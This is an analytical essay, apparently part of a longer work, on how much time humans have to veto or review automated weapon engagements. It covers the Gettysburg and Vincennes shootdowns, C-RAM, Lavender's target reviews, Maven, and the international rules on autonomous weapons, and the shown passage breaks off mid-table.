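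The IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it was failing that night. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also been unreliable and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots because its helicopter was landing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems.

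A broken IFF system is most dangerous when the crew think it works. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unknown track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that it does not answer an IFF query. If friendly jets fail to answer 2 per cent of the time, the chance that the track is a missile rises to 98 per cent. If faults mean that they fail to answer 60 per cent of the time, the chance is only about 63 per cent. A crew who do not know about the fault will be far too confident that the track is a missile.

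Planning mistakes gave the crew even less reason to expect a friendly jet. Houthi forces responded to an American strike earlier than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him, and he called his superiors to object. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two Super Hornets as unknown.

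The cruiser and the carrier had also spent little time working together. Gettysburg had been with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days before the shooting. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and too little "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser. Forceful backup means that sailors who see a mistake keep speaking up until somebody deals with it, whereas the officer on Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight spoke up only once.

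### Almost five minutes without an order

People in the strike group began to see the mistake almost at once. At 11.25 the group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols, which appear in blue, on what the crew had identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

The investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, did not cancel the engagement or order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported. That is nearly ten times as long as the warnings in the MIT drone experiment.

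This figure does not measure how long it takes to recognize an error. The investigators counted from the first report of an engagement, which did not in itself show that anything was wrong. But the lawyer saw the blue symbols in the same minute, so recognition can explain only a small part of the delay. Marine Corps Times reports that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread during those minutes but that nobody gave orders. The published accounts do not identify the battle watch captain's ship, so the delay may include time spent passing information between ships.

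The delay is also longer than the time the cruiser's own crew spent shooting, since both launches came within about a minute. Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose. Without a hold-fire order, that aircraft was at risk for several minutes, and the public accounts do not explain what protected it.

Correcting the error a minute sooner might have prevented the second launch. The second crew saw the first jet explode before the cruiser launched a missile at them, so a hold-fire order in that short interval would have stopped the launch. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The published timeline is too coarse to show whether any of those calls came before the second launch.

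### Why the second missile missed

The second crew turned on their afterburners and prepared to eject. They watched the missile's motor burn out, then felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. It fell into the sea.

The aircrew's account suggests that the missile missed because it was losing speed and the jet outran it. But a source quoted in early press reports said that the Navy was investigating whether somebody had shut off the missile's guidance, according to The Maritime Executive. The same source said the missile missed by about 100 feet, which fits the aircrew's estimate, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long.

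The published findings don't establish why the second missile missed. Motor burnout doesn't explain much by itself, because interceptors normally coast for part of their flight. The jet's acceleration or the loss of the ship's radar beam in the last seconds could have spoiled the missile's aim. The failure to order a hold fire is evidence against a deliberate abort by the battle watch captain. An operator on the cruiser could still have acted in time, although no published finding credits one. The miss therefore isn't evidence that people can correct a launch in flight, and the first missile wasn't corrected in time.

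### What information existed and who could use it

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information | A climbing track with a civil IFF code | Friendly symbols on the track, and the pilots' own radio calls |
| Who had it | Vincennes's console operators and the crew of Sides | The strike group's lawyer and the aircrew |
| Who could stop the engagement | The captain and his headquarters | The captain and the battle watch captain |
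| Time available | 38 seconds from the firing key to the hit | About a minute between the two launches |
| Correction | None before the hit; the ship still reported an F-14 at 7.19 | No order to stop for almost five minutes |

In both cases the correct information was available within the group of ships while there was still time to stop the engagement, or at least to prevent another missile. It didn't reach the person with the authority to act, or didn't convince them. On Vincennes, most of it was a few feet from the captain, but some of the crew failed to read it, and those who did failed to press the point.

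Hodges had worse information than Rogers because Gettysburg's IFF and data network were faulty, but his superiors judged him more harshly. The 1988 inquiry found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and used. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available" to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, since the correct height was available on his ship's consoles throughout. His shorter time to decide and the gunfight would count in his favour, but they would not explain why his adviser never looked at the correct height.

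The Gettysburg incident also shows why stopping an engagement can take longer than starting one. A captain who believes a missile is coming can give a single order, and the crew have rehearsed what follows. Somebody who suspects a mistake must work out which aircraft the ship is shooting at, reach the right person on a busy circuit and persuade them that the target is friendly. The crew may never have practised this. An automated weapon could fire without the captain's order or the crew's response, but stopping it by this route would take just as long.

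### The defence that the attacks were real

Both crews were under threat. Vincennes was in a gun battle, and Iranian fighters had joined an earlier clash with the US Navy in April. Rogers was also mindful of the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft had hit with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*, reports that Gettysburg's strike group had spent several hours defending itself against Houthi cruise missiles and drones. Fortune (2024) cites a military statement that ships and aircraft had shot down several drones and an anti-ship cruise missile earlier that night, and notes that sailors sometimes had only seconds to respond to Houthi fire.

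The earlier decision formula lends this defence some support. Suppose that failing to stop a real missile would kill 37 people, as the attack on Stark did. A Super Hornet like the ones Gettysburg targeted carries two people, so on lives alone the captain should hold fire only if he is at least 95 per cent sure that the target is friendly. A captain in his position could reasonably have shot at a track he thought was probably a missile but might be a jet.

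Vincennes comes off much worse under the same calculation. With 290 people on the airliner and 37 at risk from a missile, the captain should hold fire if the chance that the aircraft is an airliner is above about 11 per cent. Rogers probably did not think the chance was that high, given what his crew were telling him. But a threshold that low makes it far more important to follow up when an officer stands up and says that the aircraft may be a commercial flight.

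These figures count only lives, on the assumption that every missile would do what the Stark's attacker did and that the captain must choose at once with the information he has. The investigators' main criticism of Gettysburg concerned the hours and weeks before the shootdown. People knew that the IFF system was faulty, but that information did not go up the chain of command as it should have. In The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials repeatedly describe the shootdown and the deployment's three other accidents as preventable despite the pressure of combat.

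The number of Houthi attacks also gives some idea of how rare such errors are. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart in the investigation. If the Navy fired in response to most of those attempts, around 1 per cent of its engagements were wrong, well below Patriot's two in eleven in 2003. The comparison is loose, because attempted attacks are not engagements and the Navy may have had other near misses that it did not publish. A rate this low would be consistent with the prevalence effect, since a crew that has seen dozens of real missiles has little reason to expect a friendly jet.

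### The Navy's remedies

After Vincennes, Fogarty recommended showing each aircraft's height on the large screens and making the IFF unit follow the selected track automatically. He also wanted missile exercises to include drones that imitated airliners, transmitted the right codes and flew close to simulated attackers. Crowe added that senior officers should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the assessment just as the captain is about to fire. That check would have taken the adviser a second or two.

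Better displays could not have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown, because the information feeding them was faulty. Crowe's advice about confirming reports still applied, as did Fogarty's call to practise with friendly and hostile aircraft mixed together. One official in the Truman strike group complained to investigators that its joint training had lasted only two days, with no chance to learn from what went wrong.

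The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. It says it has also disciplined others but has not published their names or penalties. Officials told TWZ that they have spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships. The Navy has started 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands.

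The repairs should make wrong engagements rarer, though the Navy has published no test results showing by how much. In publicly describing the remedies, officials have said less about the almost five minutes that followed the first shot, and have mentioned no target for how quickly a watch officer should order a hold fire after a friendly pilot reports being shot at. An exercise could measure that response time by staging a mistaken launch and timing the interval between the first call for help and the order to stop.

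## Half a second and twenty seconds: two much-quoted figures for human review

The Truman strike group took almost five minutes to react to its mistake, but debates about autonomous weapons usually focus on much shorter times. Critics often cite the half-second in which an operator of C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, can override the machine. They also cite the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each person the AI system Lavender had marked for attack in Gaza. Only the C-RAM figure describes a veto, because strikes on the people Lavender marked did not take place until somebody approved them.

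### Where the half-second comes from

Peter W. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, published the half-second figure in *Scientific American* in July 2010, and Human Rights Watch (2012) quotes the passage. Singer wrote that people contribute mainly through "the initial programming of the robot". Once C-RAM is running, he wrote, the operator has only a veto and must use it within half a second, and few operators want to challenge the machine. The quoted passage cites no test, manual or interview for the number.

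Singer had discussed C-RAM a year earlier in two works, neither of which states how long a human has to veto a shot. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) says the system already shot down rockets and mortar rounds "without human command". *Robots at War* (Singer, 2009), an excerpt from his book *Wired for War*, credits C-RAM with shooting down 70 per cent of its targets.

By 2014 the half-second figure had spread to other weapons. The Verge's *Should a robot decide when to kill?* quotes Singer on the half-second veto ("You're mid-curse word") straight after a sentence about the Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system. The figure doesn't fit Iron Dome. According to Human Rights Watch, Iron Dome recommends a response and an operator decides whether to fire, and its radar can identify rockets up to 70 kilometres away.

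Singer may have heard the figure from an engineer or a C-RAM crew. But he was writing for a general audience, and he was imprecise about times elsewhere. He wrote that Patriot crews had "only a few seconds" in both shootdowns of 2003, while the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

His remark that operators were reluctant to overrule the gun is also hard to reconcile with the half-second figure. Nobody can see a proposal, doubt it and decide not to challenge it in half a second. If operators were reluctant, they must have had longer than that, or decided before any target appeared.

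### How a close-in gun works

C-RAM is a land version of Phalanx, which the US Navy first installed in 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. Phalanx has a search radar, a tracking radar, a computer and a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. The search radar finds an approaching object, and the computer checks whether its speed and course make it a threat. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the gun's bullets, so the computer can correct the aim until the bullets meet the target.

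The US Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* traces the land version to a request from commanders in Iraq, which the military validated in September 2004. It describes C-RAM as a set of existing systems joined by a command network, so a gun does not have to rely on its own radar alone. Human Rights Watch cites reports that 22 systems made more than 100 interceptions and gave troops more than 2,000 warnings, so telling people to take cover was evidently a large part of the job.

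Accounts differ on whether a person had to approve each burst. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Army article in which "a human operator" certifies the target after detection, which would be management by consent. Singer describes management by exception. Crews may have used both at different times.

An example with partly invented figures shows how little time an operator can have. Suppose a radar detects a mortar round 3 kilometres from the gun, approaching at 250 metres a second, and the gun must destroy it at least 500 metres away. The round covers the 2,500 metres in 10 seconds. A burst of 300 bullets takes 4 seconds at the top rate of fire, and the last bullet takes about 0.5 seconds to travel 500 metres. Mantis, a similar German system, can open fire 4.5 seconds after detecting a target about 3 kilometres away. If C-RAM needs the same time, the operator has 10 − 4 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 1 second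 left.

| Speed of the mortar round | Time left if detected at 3 km | Time left if detected at 5 km |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 3.5 s | 13.5 s |
| 250 m/s | 1.0 s | 9.0 s |
| 300 m/s | None | 6.0 s |

In the 3-kilometre column, a round travelling at about 263 metres a second leaves half a second for human review. Singer's figure is therefore realistic for a round that the radar detects late, but it is not a fixed property of the gun. Each extra kilometre of warning adds 4 seconds at 250 metres a second, and mortar rounds often stay in the air for 20 seconds or more. At 300 metres a second and 3 kilometres, the gun has too little time for a full burst even without human review.

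Half a second is longer than a simple reaction, which takes about 0.2 seconds, but it leaves no time for diagnosis. By the earlier estimate for drivers taking over a car, only about one response in 2,000 would be that fast. With the 9 seconds in the second column, the veto formula gives a 42 per cent chance of stopping a wrong engagement. Earlier detection could therefore make a C-RAM veto usable if the operator had something to check the target against.

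### What a gun crew decides in advance

Phalanx selects targets by how they move and does not identify them as friendly or hostile, so crews protect friendly aircraft mainly by controlling when and where the gun may fire. They can take it out of automatic mode, put it on hold fire, or keep it from firing into sectors where their own helicopters or ships are. The gun on USS Vincennes was on hold fire in 1988 and took no part in destroying the Iranian airliner, although notes in the Human Rights Watch report wrongly link Phalanx to the shootdown.

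Two accidents show what happens when these settings are wrong. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and a few bullets hit the Missouri. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target. The ship's gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still in range. Both aviators ejected safely. A crew member with a veto could have done little once either gun opened fire, but a decision made a minute earlier could have prevented either accident.

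Whether such settings count as human control is disputed. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", and that control at the moment of use matters most.

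Their criticism fits Patriot better than C-RAM. A Patriot operator has to judge whether a particular track is an airliner, which no setting can do in advance. A mortar round follows an arc that aircraft do not fly, so a C-RAM crew that keeps friendly helicopters away has dealt with most of the risk before the gun fires. But Human Rights Watch notes that even a successful interception can scatter fragments over a populated area, and the crew has to weigh that danger when choosing where to put the gun and when to switch it on.

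Singer's figure supports the narrow conclusion that nobody can reliably correct a close-in gun after it selects a target that was detected late. It doesn't measure how often the gun selects the wrong target, or how many wrong engagements crews prevent through the settings they choose. Armed forces don't seem to have published either number for C-RAM.

### Vehicle protection systems

Some armoured vehicles carry an automatic defence that reacts faster still. Its radar detects an incoming rocket-propelled grenade, and the system fires a countermeasure to destroy it. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) reports that this happens before the crew are aware of the attack. A grenade fired from 100 metres away and averaging 250 metres a second arrives in 0.4 seconds, so even a crew who needed no time to think would barely have time to press a button.

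These systems have no veto window. They belong at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and informs the human afterwards. The crew decides whether to keep the system on, and the main reason to turn it off is that the countermeasure can injure soldiers walking beside the vehicle. A commander has to make that decision before driving into a street with infantry alongside.

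The lack of a veto is easier to accept here because few harmless objects fly towards a tank at hundreds of metres a second. Slower or more varied targets would be harder to identify, and would usually allow more time to identify them.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine's Octopus, a drone that destroys other drones in flight, is used against slower targets. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief commentary on Ukraine's use of automated weapons, says Octopus does not require a person to approve each interception. The commentary argues that insisting on approval during a mass raid could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire "within fractions of a second" under rules set in advance.

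That argument is stronger about the number of drones than about their speed. Russia's long-range attack drones fly at roughly 50 metres a second, so one that radar detects 20 kilometres away takes nearly 7 minutes to arrive. Suppose 120 of them cross the detection line over 10 minutes and an interceptor needs 2 minutes to reach its target. The last decision is then due almost 15 minutes after the first drone appears. In that time, one operator could make about 88 10-second reviews, and two could review the whole raid.

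Human review also requires a working data link, which Russian jamming may cut, and people to watch the screens. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorized strength. Jamming and short staffing are good reasons to automate, but they do not show that no human could react in time. More staff or better software could restore a human veto over interceptor drones, whereas mortar rounds will always fall too fast for some gun crews.

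Another argument for automating interceptors is that their mistakes do less harm. If an interceptor wrongly attacks a friendly drone, the army usually loses a machine, while a missed attack drone may hit a block of flats. If missing the attack drone would do ten times as much harm as losing the friendly one, the earlier decision formula justifies a veto only when the operator is at least 91 per cent sure of a mistake. Ukraine has also closed its airspace to civil flights, so its interceptors are not operating among airliners like the one the Vincennes shot down. An army that used the same interceptors near an open airport would need a much lower threshold for a veto.

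The Cipher Brief gives no figures for how many friendly drones Octopus has attacked or how its results compare with interceptions that a person approved. It notes that full autonomy is still rare in Ukraine, where most weapons use automation to navigate through jamming or to guide the last part of an attack.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The 20-second figure comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published on 3 April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. The article relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and worked with AI that generated targets. They described Lavender as a program that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. In the first weeks of the war, the program marked as many as 37,000 people.

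According to Abraham, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp". The same source reported personally spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, to check that the person was male. Another source, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said that someone had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

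The figure is one officer's estimate of their own habit early in the war, not an average from records, though a second officer's account broadly supports it. Anonymous officers may misremember or have reasons to make the process sound worse than it was. But these officers were describing something they had done themselves, which makes them better witnesses than an outsider repeating a number.

Unlike the C-RAM operator, the officer could have spent an hour on a name and delayed the strike. The target might have moved in the meantime, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that this risk was the reason for the 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. At an hour each, a hundred analysts would need a little over nine weeks. These totals assume that somebody reviewed every name once, which the reports do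 not establish. The short review reflects a decision about how many people to assign, how quickly to attack and how much checking to require.

### What the officer was checking

Some experiments have allowed less than 20 seconds. The West Point cadets identified aircraft fairly well in 10 seconds or less, but each decision rested on a single picture. Deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group can require reviewing his communications, movements and contacts, and possibly consulting an analyst who knows the area. A reviewer can confirm in 20 seconds that a target is male, but that is far too little time to read an intelligence file.

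The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) puts Lavender's error rate, as +972 reported it, at 10 per cent. The table shows the results of three possible reviews of 1,000 names, assuming that this rate is right, so that 100 of the names are wrong, and that the officer never rejects a correct name.

| Share of wrong names that the officer catches | Wrong names approved | Share of approved names that are wrong |
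|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| One in five | 80 | 8.2% |
| Four in five | 20 | 2.2% |

If a fifth of the wrongly marked people were women, checking the target's sex would give the middle row. That check would not protect a man whom Lavender had confused with somebody else. The bottom row would require a different check, such as a short summary of the evidence for and against each person. All three reviews could last 20 seconds, so the length of the review cannot show which row is closest to what happened.

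Under the decision formula, an officer who approves a name with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and learns nothing more about it, is acting as if killing the wrong person were less than nine times as bad as sparing a militant. This comparison leaves out harm to anyone else in the building. Commanders who permit such approvals have made this judgement for the officer, whatever the officer does with the 20 seconds.

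### The denial and the later reporting

The Israeli military rejects this account. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's response that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the military also says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions.

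The response sets out the rule for analysts, while Abraham's sources describe what happened in practice. Both could be accurate if officers ignored the rule, or followed it by treating a check of the target's sex as an examination. Skitka's students missed as many errors after an instruction to verify as without one, so such a rule is weak evidence about behaviour. The military could answer more fully by publishing how long reviews took and how many names its analysts rejected, though it would probably regard those numbers as secret.

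Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts partly compatible, since both include a machine that gathers data and a person who approves the result. It argues that the legal and ethical problem lies in what happens after the data is gathered, because gathering data is not the same as analysing it. It also raises the question of whether a second line of analysts vetted each target before passing it to the team that handled the strike. If so, the 20 seconds was only one stage of the review, but otherwise it may have been nearly all of it.

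Kahn and colleagues go further in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets. They write that the early reports, in which operators "would only have seconds" to decide on a strike, were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept under their rules of engagement. They cite a 2024 *Washington Post* article by Elizabeth Dwoskin and say the wider controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

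Abraham's source, an officer, described choosing to spend 20 seconds on a review. The footnote corrects the common misreading that Lavender gave officers a few seconds before a strike went ahead. The officer's choice is consistent with commanders having set a low standard of proof. If they were content with a 10 per cent error rate, they would have seen little purpose in a longer check. The footnote gives no other review time, so it weakens the claim that a time limit forced the officers to hurry, but leaves open how long they took.

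Some later writing treats the 20-second figure as established fact. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may rubber-stamp AI recommendations and says observers have already seen this in Gaza, but it does not mention the denial. Abraham's report is serious evidence of rubber-stamping, but it rests on a few anonymous accounts, and nobody has published data that could test them.

### How volume shortens a review

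The Cipher Brief commentary gives the example of Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Humans still validate the targets and decide which ones are worth scarce ammunition, but the commentary raises the question of when that validation becomes nominal.

Whether an army can review every target carefully depends on staffing. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 targets take about 67 hours, less than a week's work for two people. At 5 minutes each, they take 1,000 hours, a week's work for 25. An army that can spare 25 analysts can review the whole output with reasonable care, especially since a tank in a field is usually easier to verify than a person's membership of an armed group. Two analysts would have to rush or ignore most of the list.

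The Cipher Brief recommends treating near-100 per cent approval under a heavy load as a warning sign and auditing how often people change the system's recommendations. The audit is a good idea, but a high approval rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Planting wrong targets in a training exercise would reveal more.

### Maven and the 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States used AI on a larger scale in its war against Iran in 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven and combines data from many sensors with software that recognizes objects in images. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider such systems a key part of how US forces attacked thousands of targets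 in a short time.

Those minutes measure how quickly information reached a commander. Nobody appears to have published how long people then spent reviewing each target. A faster process does not necessarily mean a shorter review. If finding and approving a target used to take 10 hours, including 9.5 hours of waiting for images, copying coordinates and passing files between offices, software that cut those delays to 5 minutes would reduce the total to 35 minutes and leave the half-hour of human judgement unchanged. But if the whole process took 10 minutes, the review could not have lasted longer than that.

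The available staffing figures do not settle the matter either. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to make accurate targeting 100 times faster with only 20 people. They compare its performance with that of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. The earlier team was also about 100 times larger, so the reported factor may describe the saving in staff rather than time.

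A small team can give each target only limited attention. Suppose a campaign produces 1,000 targets a day and 10 of the 20 people are on duty at a time. A target arrives every 86 seconds, and each can have about 14 minutes of one person's time if the team does nothing else. If five people must check every target separately, each has less than 3 minutes per target. The actual review time could be much longer, because planners may have studied many of the targets for months before the war, or shorter if the same people also had to track moving launchers.

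Central Command could probably work out the true review times, since software of this kind normally records when a user opens and approves an item. It would still need to know what share of wrong targets reviewers rejected. Investigators could estimate that by re-examining a random sample of approved and rejected targets without a time limit.

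## Rules and proposals that rely on a human who can intervene

None of the main texts on autonomous weapons sets a minimum time for a person to intervene. They call for "appropriate" judgement or "timely" deactivation and leave each armed force to decide what those words mean for a particular weapon. In November 2026 governments extended their work on an international instrument by two years, so they are unlikely to agree on a minimum before late 2028, if at all.

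### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the definition includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which operators can override but which can fire without their input. Patriot in its automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, even when two people are supervising it.

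The operators of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. That standard suits a gun that fires many bursts, because an operator may see the first one go wrong and stop the rest. It is much less useful when a single missile is heading for an airliner, since the first hit is already unacceptable. The directive does not specify how many seconds the operator should have or how often the operator should succeed.

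The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Hawley complained that the earlier requirement for "positive human control" of Patriot was also undefined.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they attack only equipment and defend against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle by hand. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited this exemption to the defence of manned bases, ships and vehicles. The 2023 text also exempts weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Breaking Defense, thinks makes an armed robot easier to develop. Patriot, Phalanx and C-RAM fit the exemption when they shoot at missiles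 or shells, so the weapons with the shortest veto windows get the least senior scrutiny. The directive also allows waivers of the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Under its final text, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. States should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

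The experiments give modest support to the training measure. Teaching Skitka's students about automation errors reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Like the directive, the deactivation measure sets no time limit, so a state could comply with a control that works perfectly but takes a minute to reach.

### The United Nations draft

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Between 2024 and 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days to draft elements of an instrument on these weapons. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), lists measures states should use to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

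| Measure in the draft | What it would mean for a weapon with a veto |
|---|---|
| A human in a responsible chain of command assesses legal obligations | Somebody must judge the use of the weapon, though not necessarily each launch |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | A commander decides beforehand where, when and at what the weapon may fire |
| The system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters | The software may not widen its list of targets during a raid |
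| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | A veto is one option among several |

A weapon that destroys itself after a set time would satisfy the last measure as worded, even if nobody could cancel an attack.

A separate clause would have states take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", without specifying which measures. A government could comply by ordering operators to verify each proposal and adding a prompt to the screen, although neither step reduced errors among the students Skitka tested. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the group in March 2026 that automation bias threatens meaningful human control.

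The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which lost its references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the automation-bias clause among the deletions, which is weak evidence that it survived.

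Removing the word "reliability" could affect a weapon crew. An operator who doesn't know the system's error rate cannot tell how seriously to take a doubt about it, and a state with no duty to measure reliability may never learn that rate.

Several governments also read "control" loosely. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said the text should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia wanted states to choose their own forms of control, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

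The group's definition creates an odd boundary. In den Bosch put on record that it depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, Patriot seems to count as autonomous because it has an automatic mode, even when its crew approves every launch. A weapon that cannot fire without approval falls outside the definition, however little thought goes into the approval. The strikes on people Lavender had marked would also fall outside it, because an officer authorized them.

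### What the Red Cross wants, and what the conference decided

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for binding rules that include effective human supervision and timely intervention. Most of its proposals concern decisions made before an attack. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also asks for a ban on those that target people and a rule that the rest may target only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships.

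The last rule would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. An autonomous weapon that recognized the bus as a target might strike it after the soldiers had gone.

Even these rules would have permitted the two Patriot shootdowns, because rules about what a weapon may target help only if the weapon identifies the target correctly. Missiles are military objectives by nature, and the software labelled a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in one case and reported a ballistic missile that did not exist in the other.

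The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the convention works by consensus.

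The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate, and three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the issue to the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026). Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the outstanding disagreements. The new mandate does not require the experts to consider how long a veto window should be, so armed forces will keep choosing among the remedies below themselves.

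### Requiring approval for every launch

One response to short windows is to replace management by exception with management by consent. The Defense Science Board recommended a step in that direction for Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns, and the US Air Force had already imposed a version of it during the invasion of Iraq. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that a weapon is in effect fully autonomous if its human supervision is too limited, which implies that a token veto should not count as control.

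The two modes differ only when an operator fails to answer a proposal in time. The weapon then launches under exception but not under consent. If one in a hundred of these unanswered proposals is wrong, consent spares one friendly or civilian aircraft for every 99 real threats it lets through. Consent is then better only if a wrong engagement does more than 99 times as much harm as a missed threat. A longer window leaves fewer proposals unanswered but doesn't change this ratio.

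The ratio depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If two proposals in eleven are wrong, as in Patriot's record from 2003, consent is better once a wrong engagement does 4.5 times as much harm. An army that doesn't know its system's error rate in a given area therefore cannot know which mode to use there.

Advocates of consent can reply that missiles are the hardest case. Attack drones are slow enough that, in the earlier example, two operators could review all 120 in a raid spread over ten minutes. Patriot crews already change modes for ballistic missiles, so an army could require consent for everything slower. That answers the objection about time, but requiring approval can be as poor a check as allowing a veto. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently approved the launch, and pilots who had to consent to their flight computers' actions often missed the conflicts.

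### Deciding the limits in advance

The ICRC and the UN draft put more weight on restricting where, when and at what a weapon may fire. A commander who sets these limits before an attack has hours to consult flight schedules and other units, while an operator with a veto may have ten seconds and a single screen. The veto then serves as a backup for stopping attacks that the limits fail to exclude.

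Suppose 50 friendly or civilian flights a day pass through the area a battery defends, and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile.

| Safeguard | Average time between wrong engagements |
|---|---|
| None | 200 days |
| A veto with a 5-second window (stops 21%) | 253 days |
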